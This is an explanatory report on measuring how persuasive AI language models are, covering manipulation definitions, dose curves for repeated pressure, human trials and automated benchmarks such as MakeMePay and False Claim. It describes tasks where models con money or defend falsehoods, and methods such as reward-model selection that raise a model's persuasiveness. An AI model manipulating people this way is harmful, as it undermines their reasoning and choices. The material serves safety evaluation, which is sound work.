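# Evaluating how persuasive AI systems are, and when repeated pressure backfires

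## What persuasiveness means and how added pressure can fail

An evaluation of persuasiveness measures how far an AI system can change people's opinions, intentions or actions. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. In a typical test, a model argues for one side in a conversation about a policy, an investment or a health choice, and the tester records what the other person thinks or does afterwards. The party trying to change a view or an action is the persuader, and the other party is the listener, who may be a person or a second model playing the part of one.

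Most tests produce one number for persuasiveness at one level of effort, so they don't measure what happens if the persuader continues. A listener who has shifted a little after two appeals may shift further after six, stay where they are, or turn against the proposal.

Researchers usually measure persuasiveness as a persuasive effect, which is the average outcome among listeners who met the persuader minus the average in a control group. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, if the first group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Its meaning depends on what the control group did. An active control has a conversation of similar form on an unrelated topic, with no attempt to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants, in which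 the control group instead read static information cards that also leaned towards one side. The effects it reports are therefore what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and the same conversation would probably look stronger against an active control.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, sort persuasion outcomes into attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Some studies instead ask people how convincing a message seems, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that these ratings may overstate the message's real influence.

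### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is a deliberate attempt to influence what someone believes or does by communicating with them. An attempt counts as persuasion even if it fails. The definition excludes coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's options, and nudging, which changes how the options are presented.

In rational persuasion, the persuader openly offers facts, reasons and evidence, and the listener changes their mind only if these survive scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, gives two examples from health care. In the first, a model supplies facts that help a patient decide well, while in the second,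 a model uses fear to press the patient into an ill-informed and harmful decision.

In King's pair, the honest method leads to the good result and the dishonest method to the bad one, but a dishonest method can also have a good result. For example, a misleading, frightening message might get someone to give up smoking. King's wording ties manipulation to harmful choices, so this message is hard to classify. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its process alone, so the message counts as manipulation even though the smoker benefits, and it would still count if the smoker ignored it. They call damage to a person's reasoning "process harm" and any damage from the resulting belief or action "outcome harm". By contrast, they describe Article 5 of the EU's AI Act as prohibiting manipulative techniques only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

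The choice of definition affects how testers can study manipulation. They can look for a manipulative process in transcripts before anyone releases the model. To measure outcomes, they need listeners, and because doing real harm to volunteers would be unethical, experiments have to use mild stand-ins. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much participants were influenced, so neither measure can reliably replace the other.

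Repeated pressure is hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation. A persuader that makes a sound argument and then repeats it nine times adds no new evidence, though the repetition may help a listener who had forgotten the argument. But a listener who gives in because they are tired of the conversation has not been convinced by reasoning. On the process definition, the later appeals then look much more like manipulation, even though every sentence in them is true.

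### Ability, willingness and tendency

A model's persuasion score can reflect how far the model moves listeners when it tries (ability), whether it tries when told to (willingness), and whether it starts persuading when nobody has asked (tendency). Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, separate these properties after running nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models. All nine tests instruct the model to persuade, so their scores combine ability with willingness and don't measure tendency.

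A single score that combines a model's willingness to persuade with its effectiveness can mislead. Suppose a model attempts a share *w* of its tasks, moves listeners by an average of *a* points when it does, and scores zero whenever it refuses. Its overall score is *w* × *a*. A model that always complies and moves listeners by 4 points scores 4, and so does a model that complies 40% of the time and moves them by 10. The first is a weak persuader. The second is a strong one that often refuses, and it becomes far more dangerous if someone finds a way past its refusals. How much more is uncertain, because the tasks it accepted may have been the easier ones.

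Testers can score refusals as zero to measure how persuasive a model is in public use, or exclude them to measure how persuasive it is when it cooperates. The gap between ability and willingness can be large enough to change how models rank. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from success. They also note that some refusals are easy to miss, as when a model told to defend a false claim writes a fluent paragraph correcting it.

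Akbulut and colleagues use the related terms efficacy, for the change in listeners, and propensity, for how often the model uses manipulative cues. They measured propensity under two sets of instructions, both of which gave the model a covert goal. The first also told it to use particular manipulative techniques, while the second specified no techniques and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. The second condition is closer to the model's default behavior, but it does not measure tendency as defined here, which would require giving the model no position to advance.

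A model's willingness to persuade becomes a particular problem when a tester varies the pressure. Suppose the instructions call for fourteen appeals, but the model softens or stops after eight. The effect will level off because the model eased the pressure, but it will look as if the listeners had stopped responding. A tester has to count the appeals the model delivered as well as those the instructions required.

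### Dose and its units

Dose is the amount of persuasion a listener receives, measured in a stated unit. There are several possible units, and changing the dose in any of them also changes other things.

| Unit | What one unit is | What may change along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Push | One explicit attempt to get the listener to accept the advocated position | Content and tone of the appeal |
| Turn | One listener message and the persuader's reply | Number of pushes, small talk, the listener's own arguments |
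| Claim | One statement that a fact-checker could check | Length and accuracy of the messages |
| Session | One separate conversation | Time to reflect, or to forget |
| Rated forcefulness | One step on a scale of how hard a message presses | Politeness, apparent confidence |

These units cannot be converted into one another. One turn may hold three pushes or none, and the number of claims in a conversation, its claim density, can double while the number of turns stays the same. Turns are not a standard measure either. Dementaviciute and colleagues count rounds, each made up of one message from the model under test and the listener's reply, and their nine tests range from a single piece of writing to fifteen rounds of conversation. In one test, a simulated diner hears five rounds of argument for eating less meat, while in another, a model defending a subjective opinion gets four rounds. Akbulut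 and colleagues required at least five exchanges. A difference between two of these results could come from the persuader, the topic or the length, and readers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

In some tests, the tester does not control the length of the conversation. MakeMePay, a game from OpenAI in which the model plays a con artist asking for money, ends at the first donation, when the target withdraws, or after ten turns. Donors who gave early therefore had shorter conversations than reluctant donors. Anyone who compared the two groups might conclude that extra turns reduce generosity, even if every turn had helped persuade the donors. The number of turns is partly a result of persuasion, so it cannot serve as a dose, which the tester has to set in advance.

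The content of added persuasion matters as much as its quantity. A persuader arguing for a charge on cars that enter a city centre can repeat the argument that the charge will cut congestion. It can add new arguments, first about air quality and then about money for buses. It can also press harder, telling the listener that no reasonable person could object and that they should agree now. Each approach increases the number of persuasive attempts, but they are different treatments and fail in different ways.

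Repetition helps a listener who missed the point or did not absorb it, but adds little after that. New arguments give the listener new reasons, but a persuader that starts with its best ones will have only weaker ones left by the tenth push. Pressing harder gives the listener no reasons and may provoke reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels is threatened. If the persuader can mix all three as the pushes accumulate, the test measures only their combined effect. If that effect falls, the tester will not know whether tedium, weak arguments or pressure caused it.

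### An invented dose curve

The figures below are invented. Suppose a tester randomly assigns listeners to receive 0, 2, 6, 10 or 14 pushes in favour of the congestion charge, then asks each listener to rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. The group with no pushes, which talks about something else for a similar time, is the active control, so its effect is zero by definition.

| Pushes | Average agreement | Persuasive effect (points) | Change per added push |
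|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 55 | +5 | +2.5 |
| 6 | 59 | +9 | +1 |
| 10 | 55 | +5 | −1 |
| 14 | 43 | −7 | −3 |

Between 2 and 6 pushes there are diminishing returns, with each added push bringing 1 point where the earliest pushes brought 2.5. Between 6 and 10 there is wear-out, meaning that 10 pushes have a smaller total effect than 6. Listeners who received 10 pushes are still 5 points closer to supporting the charge than the control group, who heard nothing about it. At 14 pushes there is a boomerang, meaning that listeners end up 7 points further from the advocated position than the control group.

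Writers on persuasion often use "backfire" for both wear-out and boomerang, and it isn't always clear which they mean. Readers can tell by checking the comparison group. Testers can detect wear-out by comparing a high dose of persuasion with a lower one, but to detect a boomerang they need a group of listeners who received no persuasion. Without that group, a study can show that ten pushes do worse than six, but not that ten do worse than none.

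The turning point is the dose with the largest effect. Of the doses in the table, six pushes had the largest effect, but nobody tried 5 or 8, and the true peak could be anywhere between 2 and 10. The break-even dose is the dose beyond the turning point at which the effect has fallen back to zero, here somewhere between 10 and 14. A straight line between those two results would cross zero at 10 + 5/3, or about 11.7 pushes, but the data don't show whether the effect falls in a straight line.

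Testing only one number of pushes would have missed nearly all of this, because the persuader looks strong at 6 pushes and counterproductive at 14. Testing two numbers can mislead just as badly. A tester who chose 2 and 10 would find 5 points both times and might report that extra pressure makes no difference. For anyone worried about misuse, the 9-point peak matters most, because a capable manipulator can learn to stop at 6 pushes, and the backfire at 14 then offers little protection.

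The averages also don't show how individual listeners behaved. A mean of −7 could arise because everyone moved 7 points away, or because one listener in five moved 35 points away and the rest did not move. These two cases would need different explanations.

### Who asks for such tests

Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, commit to analysing several named risks from their most advanced models, including harmful manipulation, partly by testing the models. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, emphasises influence over multiple turns. The Code also lists the capability to manipulate separately from the tendency to do so.

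Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) contains a threshold for models that can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and are likely to cause severe harm by doing so. The company introduced a manipulation threshold in September 2025 and still labels it exploratory.

By contrast, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three areas of dangerous capability and no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, an argument thezvi found wholly unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company was still applying the framework in August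 2026, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Both the EU definition and Google DeepMind's threshold refer to influence over the course of an interaction, but neither specifies how long that interaction should be.

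## Measuring persuasion in randomised trials with people

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which participants talk with the persuader. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in what happens after that choice, so a gap between their final answers is an effect of the conversation.

Three papers led by Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, use nearly the same procedure. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares models and ways of making them more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with skilled people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) records whether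 participants signed petitions and gave money.

### The steps of a trial

The tester begins by choosing the issues and the stance the persuader will argue for on each. For their first ten stances in the *Science* trials, Hackenburg and colleagues drew on opinion polls and looked for a range of policy areas, a balance of left-leaning and right-leaning positions, and moderate public support. Moderate support matters because a listener who already agrees at 98 out of 100 has almost no room to move up. The researchers later added 697 stances, some drafted by GPT-4o, and checked the list by hand. With 707 stances, one odd topic cannot decide the result. The expert trials used only ten, and elite debaters picked the ones they expected to argue best, so the measured effects come from stances that favour a persuader.

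Listeners then rate their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100, usually on three similar questions whose scores the tester averages. The starting score lets the tester correct for chance differences between the groups and see whether opponents respond differently from supporters. However, a listener who has just answered 40 may guess the purpose of the study when the same questions return.

Researchers then assign participants to groups at random. They do this after any checks on attention or writing, so that those checks exclude people equally from every group. In the expert trials, software assigned each listener on arrival to an AI, a human persuader or a control conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell listeners whether their partner was a person.

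In all three papers, conversations could last 2 to 10 turns. They averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes in the *Science* trials, and 4.9 turns and 7 minutes in the petition trials. The median in the expert trials on policy was 6 turns and 14 minutes. Listeners in the *Science* and expert trials could stop after the second turn, so the number of turns was not assigned.

After the conversation, listeners answer the same questions again. The tester then compares them with the control group, as in these invented figures:

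| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the persuader | 49 | 61 | +12 |
| Active control | 49 | 51 | +2 |

Listeners who met the persuader moved 12 points. The control group moved 2 points although nobody argued with them, so the persuasive effect is 10 points. People may reconsider when they see a question twice, or correct a hasty first answer, and the listeners who met the persuader could have done the same. A test without a control group would count those 2 points as persuasion.

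Real groups rarely start at exactly the same score, so testers usually estimate the effect with a regression:

final score = *a* + *b* × starting score + *τ* × *T*

Here *T* is 1 for listeners who met the persuader and 0 for controls, and *τ* is the persuasive effect. The coefficient *b* is how much final answers rise, on average, for each extra point in starting answers. If *b* is 0.8 and the treated group happened to start 2 points higher, that difference accounts for 1.6 points of the final gap, so a raw gap of 10 points gives an estimated effect of 8.4 points.

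Hackenburg and colleagues also adjust for the issue, the listener's earlier conversations, and the particular persuader and listener. Adjusting for the persuader and listener matters because 56 debaters held 1,030 conversations. Conversations with the same debater resemble one another, so the 1,030 conversations provide less information than they would if each had a different debater.

The control group in the expert trials chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject. In the petition trials, Hackenburg and colleagues used control chats about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. This kind of control removes the effects of chatting to a machine, of time passing and of answering the questions twice, but not the effect of participants knowing what their chat partner wanted them to say.

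### What makes a model more persuasive

The *Science* trials ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 19 models. The 76,977 "participants" in the published paper's abstract are responses, and Hackenburg and colleagues give the number of people as 42,357. Many people therefore came back for another conversation, usually on another issue.

The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect. The last column gives the starting level where the paper reports a comparable one.

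| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.59 | 10.6 (current leading models) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | – |
| Reward model choosing the replies, open models | +2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, commercial models | +0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8.3 |
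| Personal information about the listener | +0.43 | 8.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text, GPT-4o | +2.94 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text, GPT-4.5 | +3.60 | 6.9 |

The figure for computing power comes from a line fitted through 17 models of very different sizes. Among open models that the researchers tuned in the same way, the gain was 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Among models that companies tuned with their own undisclosed methods, it was 0.32 points (95% confidence interval −1.18 to 1.85). Differences in tuning may be hiding an effect of size in commercial models.

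This tuning, called post-training, covers everything a developer does after the main training run to shape how a model behaves. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be equal in size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. OpenAI has not published exactly what it changed, so the trial cannot show what caused the difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025, preprint) also post-trained models themselves. They trained a reward model, a second program that scores possible replies, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a listener most. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. They estimated that this increased the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, by about 3 points, from 6 to 9. This made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which matters for misuse because people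 can run a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B on a laptop. Training models to imitate the most successful conversations had no clear effect (+0.26 points).

Hackenburg and colleagues tested prompting by giving each model one of eight instructions. Asking for facts and evidence worked best and also raised claim density. Moral reframing, which ties the stance to the listener's own values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. The researchers note that these last two methods may work better for human persuaders.

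Personalisation had a small effect. No method added more than 1 point, whether it gave models the listener's opinion and reasons, trained them on such information, or let the reward model use it.

They also estimated how persuasive an AI system could be if somebody combined the best model, prompt and training. Conversations under the most promising conditions had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among listeners who initially disagreed. The average across all conditions was 9.4 points. A tester who reports only that overall average could therefore understate how persuasive a determined user could make the same technology.

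### AI against skilled human persuaders

Points on a scale are hard to judge without a comparison, which the expert trials provide. They included 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 listeners between October 2025 and May 2026. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited four groups of opponents with different kinds of skill. The first was 132 ordinary crowd workers. The second was 87 of the best performers from an earlier four-round tournament in which 1,154 people had competed to persuade strangers. The third was 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and the top prize was £1,000. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising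 firm, who had each held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

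The lead in the coached debaters' row comes from the second trial alone, while the other rows pool three trials. Forty-three debaters returned for that trial after eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own transcripts. They used more facts afterwards, but their measured improvement was only 1 point (interval −0.5 to +2.5).

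The highest estimate for any one human persuader was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Among listeners who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

The setting favoured the AI systems somewhat. Persuaders had to persuade strangers in writing, and they could not paste in prepared text or type while the listener was writing. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The trials therefore show an advantage in typed conversation, but a canvasser at the door or a friend on the phone might do better.

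Earlier evidence, by contrast, showed almost no average difference between language models and human persuaders. The 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies and found a gap of 0.02 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison across different scales. However, the results varied far more than chance would explain, and an average near zero can result from the model doing better than humans in some studies and worse in others.

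The pooled studies differed in the model, the subject and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message, and there are too few of them to tell reliably which difference mattered. The meta-analysis is good evidence against a general rule that AI is more persuasive than people, at least for the systems in those studies, but poor evidence about newer models in long conversations with experts. Its result of zero is the difference between AI and people, so it doesn't show whether either is persuasive.

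### Attitudes and actions

Most of these results concern attitudes, which are easy to measure and can show small changes. But campaigners and fraudsters usually want people to do something, so testers who measure only attitudes have to assume that whatever shifts attitudes also shifts behaviour.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested that assumption in the petition trials, which collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. A model tried to get each listener to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. The researchers counted a signature only if the listener went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive messages from the organisation and submitted the form.

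Conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial and 19.7 in the second. Listeners in the first trial also gave the sponsoring organisation a larger share of a bonus payment, by 4.9 percentage points or about 8 pence. They clicked slightly more in a dull task that raised money for the organisation, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

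The researchers then checked whether the versions of the persuader that changed attitudes most also won the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first trial, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

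Each data point in this analysis is a version of the persuader, not a person, so the analysis doesn't show that people who changed their minds were no more likely to sign. It also includes few versions. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals for the correlation of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 in the first trial and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so a moderate correlation is possible. The strategies' effects on signing also varied little, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

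Other results make the gap more believable. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Someone whose agreement is already 90 out of 100 has little room to change their opinion but may never have got round to signing.

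The last of the expert trials also measured behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They told the model to explain what individual donations achieve. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

The model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The paper describes the model as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The model's listeners were more likely to give something, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

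Giving away part of an unexpected pound and signing a petition are real actions, but easy ones. Neither trial shows that a conversation could get someone to make a large regular donation or change how they vote. Given the gap between attitudes and actions, repeated pressure may start to backfire at a different point for each. A tenth push might irritate a listener into rating the cause lower and still get them to sign, so a tester who cares about both attitudes and actions has to measure both.

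### How long the effect lasts

A change in opinion measured a minute after the conversation may not last. In the *Science* trials, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again one month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained, depending on the set of conversations.

In a longer follow-up to the expert trials, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the listeners back in September 2026, and 2,782 from the three attitude trials answered again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these listeners, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Listeners from the donation trial received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what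 they gave.

The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and about a third of the listeners in the attitude trials didn't take part in it. Return rates were similar for AI and human persuaders, which makes the comparison between them more reliable. The figures of 40% at one month and 15% at ten months shouldn't be read as points on one forgetting curve, because the models, issues and listeners were different.

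Even so, most of the immediate effect disappeared within a year. If persuaders can renew it with another conversation, the number of conversations may matter more than the number of attempts to persuade in each. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

### Demand effects, dropout and paid listeners

Some listeners may say what they think the researchers want to hear, which psychologists call a demand effect. An active control, such as a chat about recycling, does not prevent this, because only the listeners who spent ten minutes hearing the case for a policy can easily guess which answer the researchers want.

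Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness can't easily explain effects that last for months. This supports treating the 1.9 points that remained as real persuasion, but it offers little evidence on whether the 11 points that vanished were real changes of opinion that faded or politeness that ended with the session. Asking participants for money or an email address helps because they then have to give something up to be polite, though a few pence is not much to give up.

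Demand effects may also grow with the number of persuasion attempts. Each attempt makes the study's aim more obvious, and a tired participant may agree just to finish. If the effect keeps rising up to the tenth attempt, part of it could be compliance with the researchers.

Dropout can distort results in a similar way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fourteen pushes have no effect on average, so listeners would end at an average of 50, like the control group. One listener in ten, however, is furious and would end at 10. If these people close the window before the final question, the rest average 54.4, and the tester reports a gain of 4.4 points when the average effect was zero. The listeners most likely to boomerang are also the most likely to leave, so dropout can hide the reversal that a test of heavy pressure is meant to detect.

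In all three papers, at most 5% of listeners left between assignment and the final question. Where the dropout rate differed between groups, the researchers checked whether it could explain their results. In the *Science* trials, Hackenburg and colleagues replaced each missing final answer with the listener's starting one, and the main findings held. This method assumes that the people who left had not changed their minds, so it would also miss any who had moved away from the position being argued.

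In the first two expert trials, fewer listeners dropped out of the AI and control groups than out of the groups with human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues used Lee bounds to account for this difference. If, for example, 97% of one group finish and 94% of the other, the tester removes 3 in every 97 finishers from the fuller group and calculates the effect twice, once without its highest scorers and once without its lowest. The two results give a range for the effect among people who would have stayed in either group. This method assumes that being in one group rather than the other doesn't make some people stay and others leave. AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders at both ends of the range.

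If people stop talking early but still answer the final questions, a tester should keep them in their randomly assigned group. Dropping everyone who heard fewer than ten pushes from a ten-push group would leave only the most patient listeners, and the comparison with the control group would no longer be random.

The listeners in these trials came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and were not a representative sample of the British public. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted the *Science* results to match the census by age, sex and education, and their conclusions did not change. They expect comparisons, such as one prompt against another, to carry over to other people better than the absolute effect in points.

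Reweighting does not correct for the effect of paying participants. People who earn about £12 an hour have a reason to keep reading, and all three papers warn that such long, attentive conversations may be hard to obtain outside paid studies. A paid trial measures the effect of a conversation on people who agree to have it. If only one person in ten would have the conversation unpaid, and those people responded as the paid participants did, a 10-point effect in the trial would average 1 point across everyone the persuader approached.

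## Testing with simulated listeners and automatic judges

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and testers can't ethically measure how much money a model could swindle from volunteers. Many therefore have a second language model play the listener, and often a third judge the result. This lets them run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone, including ones in which the model attempts fraud. But they have to assume that the simulated listener responds to persuasion roughly as a person would.

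### What goes in and how it is scored

The simplest design has no listener, only a judge that compares a model's persuasive text with another text. Dementaviciute and colleagues include two such tests in their comparison of nine automated methods. In Rationale, the model under test explains why one of two arguments would work better in a speech, and a judge model chooses between that explanation and a fixed one by GPT-4. The judge sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever text comes first. In Rewrite Text, the model rewrites a passage by a human author, and a smaller program trained on human comparisons scores the new version against the original.

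These tests measure how persuasive a text looks to a third party, and the rankings can change with the scoring method. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on 192 staged debates about British government policy. The debaters were 13 students and nine AI systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. When crowd workers compared excerpts, the AI systems took the top nine places. The researchers also scored the debates by formal rules, under which a debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. On that measure, the AI systems ranked much lower and the students were competitive. Part of the drop may reflect how readily the models concede, which shows how easily they are persuaded rather than how well they persuade.

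In the second design, a simulated listener reports its own stance. The listener in Subjective Opinion rates its support for a claim from 1 to 5 before and after a seven-message exchange. The score is the change divided by the largest change possible in that direction, so a move from 2 to 3 scores one third and a move from 4 to 5 scores 1. The listener in Reduce Meat answers three questions about its intention to eat less meat after the first round and again after the fifth, so the score leaves out any effect of the first round.

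The third design uses a rule to check whether the listener took a particular action. In MakeMePay, the listener has 100 imaginary dollars, and a program searches its replies for a payment tag. If there is no tag but the listener has mentioned a sum, another model works out how much it gave. In MakeMeSay, also from OpenAI, the persuader tries to get the listener to say a secret codeword within 15 rounds, without saying it first. The listener then tries to guess the codeword, and the persuader wins only if the guess is wrong. In both games, the persuader succeeds only if the listener acts, however eloquent the message is. But the dollars in MakeMePay are imaginary, so the listener loses nothing by giving them away.

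None of these scores is well suited to detecting a boomerang effect. MakeMePay could show wear-out at most, because a target who would have given nothing without the persuader can't give less afterwards. Scores in Reduce Meat and Subjective Opinion can be negative, but both tests compare the listener's answer with its own earlier answer instead of with those of a control group.

### Nine tests that rank the same models differently

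The fifteen models that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared ranged from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1 mini played the listener wherever a test needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge. Because the tests score in different units, the researchers compared how they rank the models, using Spearman's rank correlation:

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's places in two rankings, and *n* is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

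Two tests can disagree simply because each is noisy. To check, the researchers repeatedly split each test's items into random halves and compared the results. Eight of the nine tests gave consistent results, with reliabilities from 0.82 to 0.99. The ninth, in which a model defends a wrong answer in a three-way debate, reached only 0.74, apparently in large part because a length limit cut messages short.

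The average correlation between pairs of the eight reliable tests was 0.25 (interval 0.00 to 0.50), and the highest was 0.73. With fifteen models, a correlation of 0.25 means that a model's rank typically differs by about five places between two tests, compared with about six if the rankings were unrelated. Correcting for noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29, so the tests seem to measure different things.

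The limited agreement between tests came mainly from the weaker models, which most tests ranked near the bottom. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and 0.00 among the five frontier models (interval −0.16 to 0.19). Five models is a very small sample, and another five might produce more agreement. Still, safety rules focus mainly on the most capable models, and for these the choice of test could largely determine which one looks most persuasive.

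Refusals explain some of the disagreement. The main analysis scored a refused task as zero, and most of the heavy refusing came from Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B on manipulative tasks. Leaving refusals out raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that increase came from dropping one result, Claude Fable 5.1's zero on MakeMeSay, where it refused every game.

That correction covers only open refusals. In False Claim, a model has to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer, and the listener then answers the question. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Open and indirect refusals together ranged from 12% of paragraphs for EXAONE 4.0.1 32B to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. Models that refused more often scored lower (*ρ* = −0.81).

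Dementaviciute and colleagues then scored only the paragraphs that supported the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 91% of these, compared with a median of 63% across models. If GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections never misled the listener, its score over all paragraphs would be about 0.36 × 91%, or 33%. A model that declined 12% of the time and otherwise succeeded at the median rate would score 55% and look much more dangerous. Scoring only real attempts also changed False Claim's average correlation with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

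The rescored figures measure ability better, but models may again have accepted the easier tasks. GPT-4.1 mini was both the listener and the labeller that decided which paragraphs were real attempts.

General capability also affects which tests agree. The researchers combined each model's results on a knowledge test and an instruction-following test into one capability score, then correlated it with each persuasion ranking.

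| Test | Task | Source of the score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Listener's rating | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument | Judge's choice | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Encourage eating less meat | Listener's stated intention | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Program trained on human choices | 0.58 |
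| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a codeword | Rule and judge | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Win agreement to a harmless request | Judge's rating | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Get money by deception | Rule | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Make a falsehood believable | Listener's answer | −0.57 |

Two tests may agree only because both track capability. The partial correlation removes this shared part. If *r* is the correlation between two tests, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with capability, it equals

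(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

For Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat, *r* was 0.56. The numerator becomes 0.56 − 0.90 × 0.63, which is almost exactly zero, so capability accounted for almost all of the correlation between the two tests. Across all eight tests, controlling for capability lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15. More capable models may well be more persuasive, so a link with capability isn't a fault in itself. But a tester who reports a rising persuasion score should check whether it has risen faster than general ability.

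How closely the tests correlated seemed to depend more on the type of task than on the method of scoring. The five tests of rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, compared with 0.03 for the three manipulative tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues treat this as only a hint, because none of the eighteen groupings they tried was statistically significant after correction for the number tried.

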